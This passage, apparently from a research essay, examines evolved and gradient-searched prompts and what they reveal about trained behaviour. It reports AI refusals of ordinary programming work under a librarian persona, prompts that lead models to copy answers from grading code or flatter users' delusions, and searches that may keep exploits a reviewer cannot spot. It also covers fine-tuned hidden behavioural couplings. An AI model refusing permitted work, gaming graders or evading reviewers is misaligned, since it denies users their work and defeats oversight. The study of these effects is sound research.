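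A prompt may also miss part of what reinforcement learning would teach. Evolved prompts fully matched trained models in only one of the three settings, although training used roughly 20 to 160 times as many calls to the Qwen model. Showing the prompt writer some of the trained model's replies and their rewards raised the final reward by 0.18 in word chains. Adding the trained model's reasoning didn't help. Prompt search can therefore put part of what a trained model has learned into words, but any behaviour the prompt doesn't capture remains only in the weights.

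When Biddulph posted an early version of the work online in February 2026, commenters suggested ways to find this missing part. One was to analyse the difference between the internal activity of the trained model and that of the prompted model. Someone replied that they liked the idea but were unsure how it would work. Another suggestion was to repeat the search with different random seeds. If the same strategy kept appearing, that would be better evidence than a single prompt that the reward encourages it.

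Researchers often warn against training a model to satisfy a monitor, because the model may learn to hide what the monitor looks for. A commenter argued that prompt search avoids this danger, since the analysis would help write more accurate prompts and nobody would train the model to evade it. That holds only if the monitor doesn't affect which prompts survive. If a search discards prompts whenever a reviewer spots an exploit, it will tend to keep exploits that the reviewer can't spot. PROCTOR's teacher model, which reviews each edit before the tests, creates some of this pressure. Biddulph and Carroll edited their prompts only after each search ended, so their results don't show how strong the effect would be.

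### Searches guided by the model's internals

GEPA's prompts are readable because a language model writes them. A search that changes individual tokens doesn't tend to produce readable text, and a prompt need not make sense to people to be effective. *Intriguing properties of language models*, a project page on unreadable prompts, describes "evil twins", apparently nonsensical strings that produce the same output as an ordinary prompt.

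Saini, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, tried a different way to make a search understandable. They scored each prompt by what it does inside the model. They started with examples that show an unwanted persona, such as a sycophantic one, and examples that don't. A model represents text at each layer as a long list of numbers. Subtracting the average list for the second group from the average for the first gives a vector v, which points in the direction of the persona.

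Write e(t) for the model's internal representation at the end of prompt t. The first part of the score is

f(t) = −⟨e(t), v⟩ / ‖e(t)‖,

where ⟨e(t), v⟩ is large and positive when the two vectors point the same way. Dividing by the length of e(t) means that only its direction matters. The score is highest when the representation points directly away from the persona. Since this alone favours gibberish, the search maximises

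f(t) + (λ/n) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gives each token after the earlier ones. Unlikely tokens lower the total, and λ controls how much this matters.

The search keeps 100 prompts of eight tokens each, with different values of λ, and runs for 1,000 rounds. It uses gradients to find candidate token swaps, so it needs access to the model's weights. Saini and colleagues call this version RESGA. A second version, SAEGA, builds v from 20 features identified by a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into parts that are often easier to interpret.

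They tested three small models by comparing the probabilities each model gave to a good and a bad answer. The figures below are the percentage of questions on which the model preferred the bad answer, which agreed with the user, stated a falsehood, or chose a short-term reward over a better long-term outcome. For sycophancy, the target is 50%, which means no tendency to agree or disagree. ProTeGi is an earlier method in which a language model, here GPT-4o, writes criticisms of the prompt and rewrites it.

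| Behaviour and model | No prompt | Hand-written | ProTeGi | RESGA | SAEGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 70.5 | 54.8 | 49.9 | 49.8 |
| Sycophancy, Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0 | 72.0 | 56.1 | 50.6 | 50.0 |
| Sycophancy, Gemma 3 4B | 82.0 | 80.0 | 71.5 | 62.7 | 70.7 |
| Hallucination, Llama | 51.5 | 50.7 | 48.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Hallucination, Qwen | 45.0 | 34.8 | 47.0 | 41.5 | 40.9 |
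| Hallucination, Gemma | 58.0 | 55.1 | 38.4 | 51.2 | 49.1 |
| Short-term reward, Llama | 54.0 | 52.0 | 42.5 | 38.5 | 31.5 |
| Short-term reward, Qwen | 55.0 | 46.0 | 21.0 | 38.5 | 40.5 |
| Short-term reward, Gemma | 58.0 | 38.0 | 47.5 | 34.5 | 38.5 |

RESGA or SAEGA did best in five of the nine cases, even when compared with two methods that the table leaves out. Replacing v with a random direction removed nearly all of the benefit on sycophancy, so the persona direction matters. But the average over all nine cases was 45.8 for RESGA and 47.4 for ProTeGi, which works in ordinary language, so giving up readable text brought little benefit on these tests. Saini and colleagues also seem to have chosen their prompts using the same validation data on which they report results, which would inflate the smaller gains.

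The sycophancy result is hard to interpret because a model that answered at random would also score 50%. The bad answer often had the label "(A)", and Saini and colleagues found that some prompts, particularly RESGA's, worked by including the letter B, which made the model more likely to answer B. Such a prompt corrects the score without making the model more willing to contradict a user. They found better signs for SAEGA, whose prompts raised the probability of words like "However" and lowered that of "Yes" and "Agree".

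The strongest prompts were mostly unreadable mixtures of languages, code and word fragments. One exception was a RESGA prompt against sycophancy in Llama, "Confederate Telegraph, its editor and publisher,", which is readable but gives no hint of its purpose. Starting from an ordinary sentence produced more sensible prompts. "It is important to correct misconceptions respectfully" became "question. It is essential to correct misconceptions", and the rate of bad answers fell from 71% to 52%. The two prompts mean almost the same thing, so the difference in meaning can't explain most of the improvement.

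### Readable text and predictable behaviour

A prompt is readable if people can understand it, and predictable if they can tell from it what the model will do. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) makes the distinction formal. With weights θ, system prompt c and question x, it defines how strongly a model expresses a persona as

E[ s(x, y) ], with reply y drawn from π_θ(y | x, c),

where s scores how much of the persona a reply shows. The prompt is only one of the inputs, so the same c can produce very different behaviour with a different θ.

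In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks under several personas, with five runs of each combination. One persona was a short biography of a research librarian called Linnea, which did not mention programming or turning down work. In 55 of 60 responses under this persona, Claude pointed out that it was a librarian or that it was not a programmer. In 12 it wrote no code. The share of tests its code passed fell from 92% to 67%.

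The 12 refusals account for roughly three-quarters of that drop, assuming that those responses would otherwise have scored as well as usual. Given the same biography, GPT-5.5 never mentioned being a librarian and wrote the code, passing 95% of the tests instead of 97%. Salomon and colleagues hadn't planned to measure the disclaimers and refusals, and counted them only after noticing them, but the difference between 55 and none is still far too large to be chance. Nothing in the biography suggests that it would matter so much more for one model than for the other, though someone might have guessed that a librarian would be a poor choice for programming.

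Training can also attach a hidden behaviour to an innocent instruction. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) fine-tuned models to link pairs of behaviours, then gave them system prompts that asked for one behaviour without mentioning the other. The unmentioned behaviour appeared in 56%, 47% and 45% of responses for the three pairs tested. This shows that reading a prompt can't rule out such links, but because the researchers created them on purpose, it doesn't show how common they are in ordinary models.

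Biddulph and Carroll found milder cases in their own experiments, mostly after sanitisation had removed the main description of an exploit. Describing the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made it copy answers from the fake grading code more often. Asking for jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. They think a careful person would notice that these phrases look odd or unnecessary. That is plausible for "logic engine", but evolved prompts also contain many harmless odd phrases. Earlier tests also found that even a persona's name or favourite colour can change performance.

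A prompt can also accurately describe an exploit that the model doesn't reliably use. On hinted questions, the judge found an exploit in 30 of the 56 prompts that rarely caused hacking. Most of these 30 told the model to repeat an answer it had supposedly given earlier, but the user's message told it not to rely on that answer, and the model often obeyed the user. In one test, deleting the user's instruction raised the prompt's reward from 0.69 to 0.87.

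Reading an evolved prompt is therefore a good way to decide what to test. If a sentence looks suspicious, the shop can delete it and run the same complaints again on the model that will serve its customers. The shop also has to test for faults that no sentence suggests. A persona that begins "You are the customer's oldest friend" contains nothing about refunds, so the shop has to try the assistant on complaints that the order record contradicts to find out whether it now grants refunds it shouldn't.
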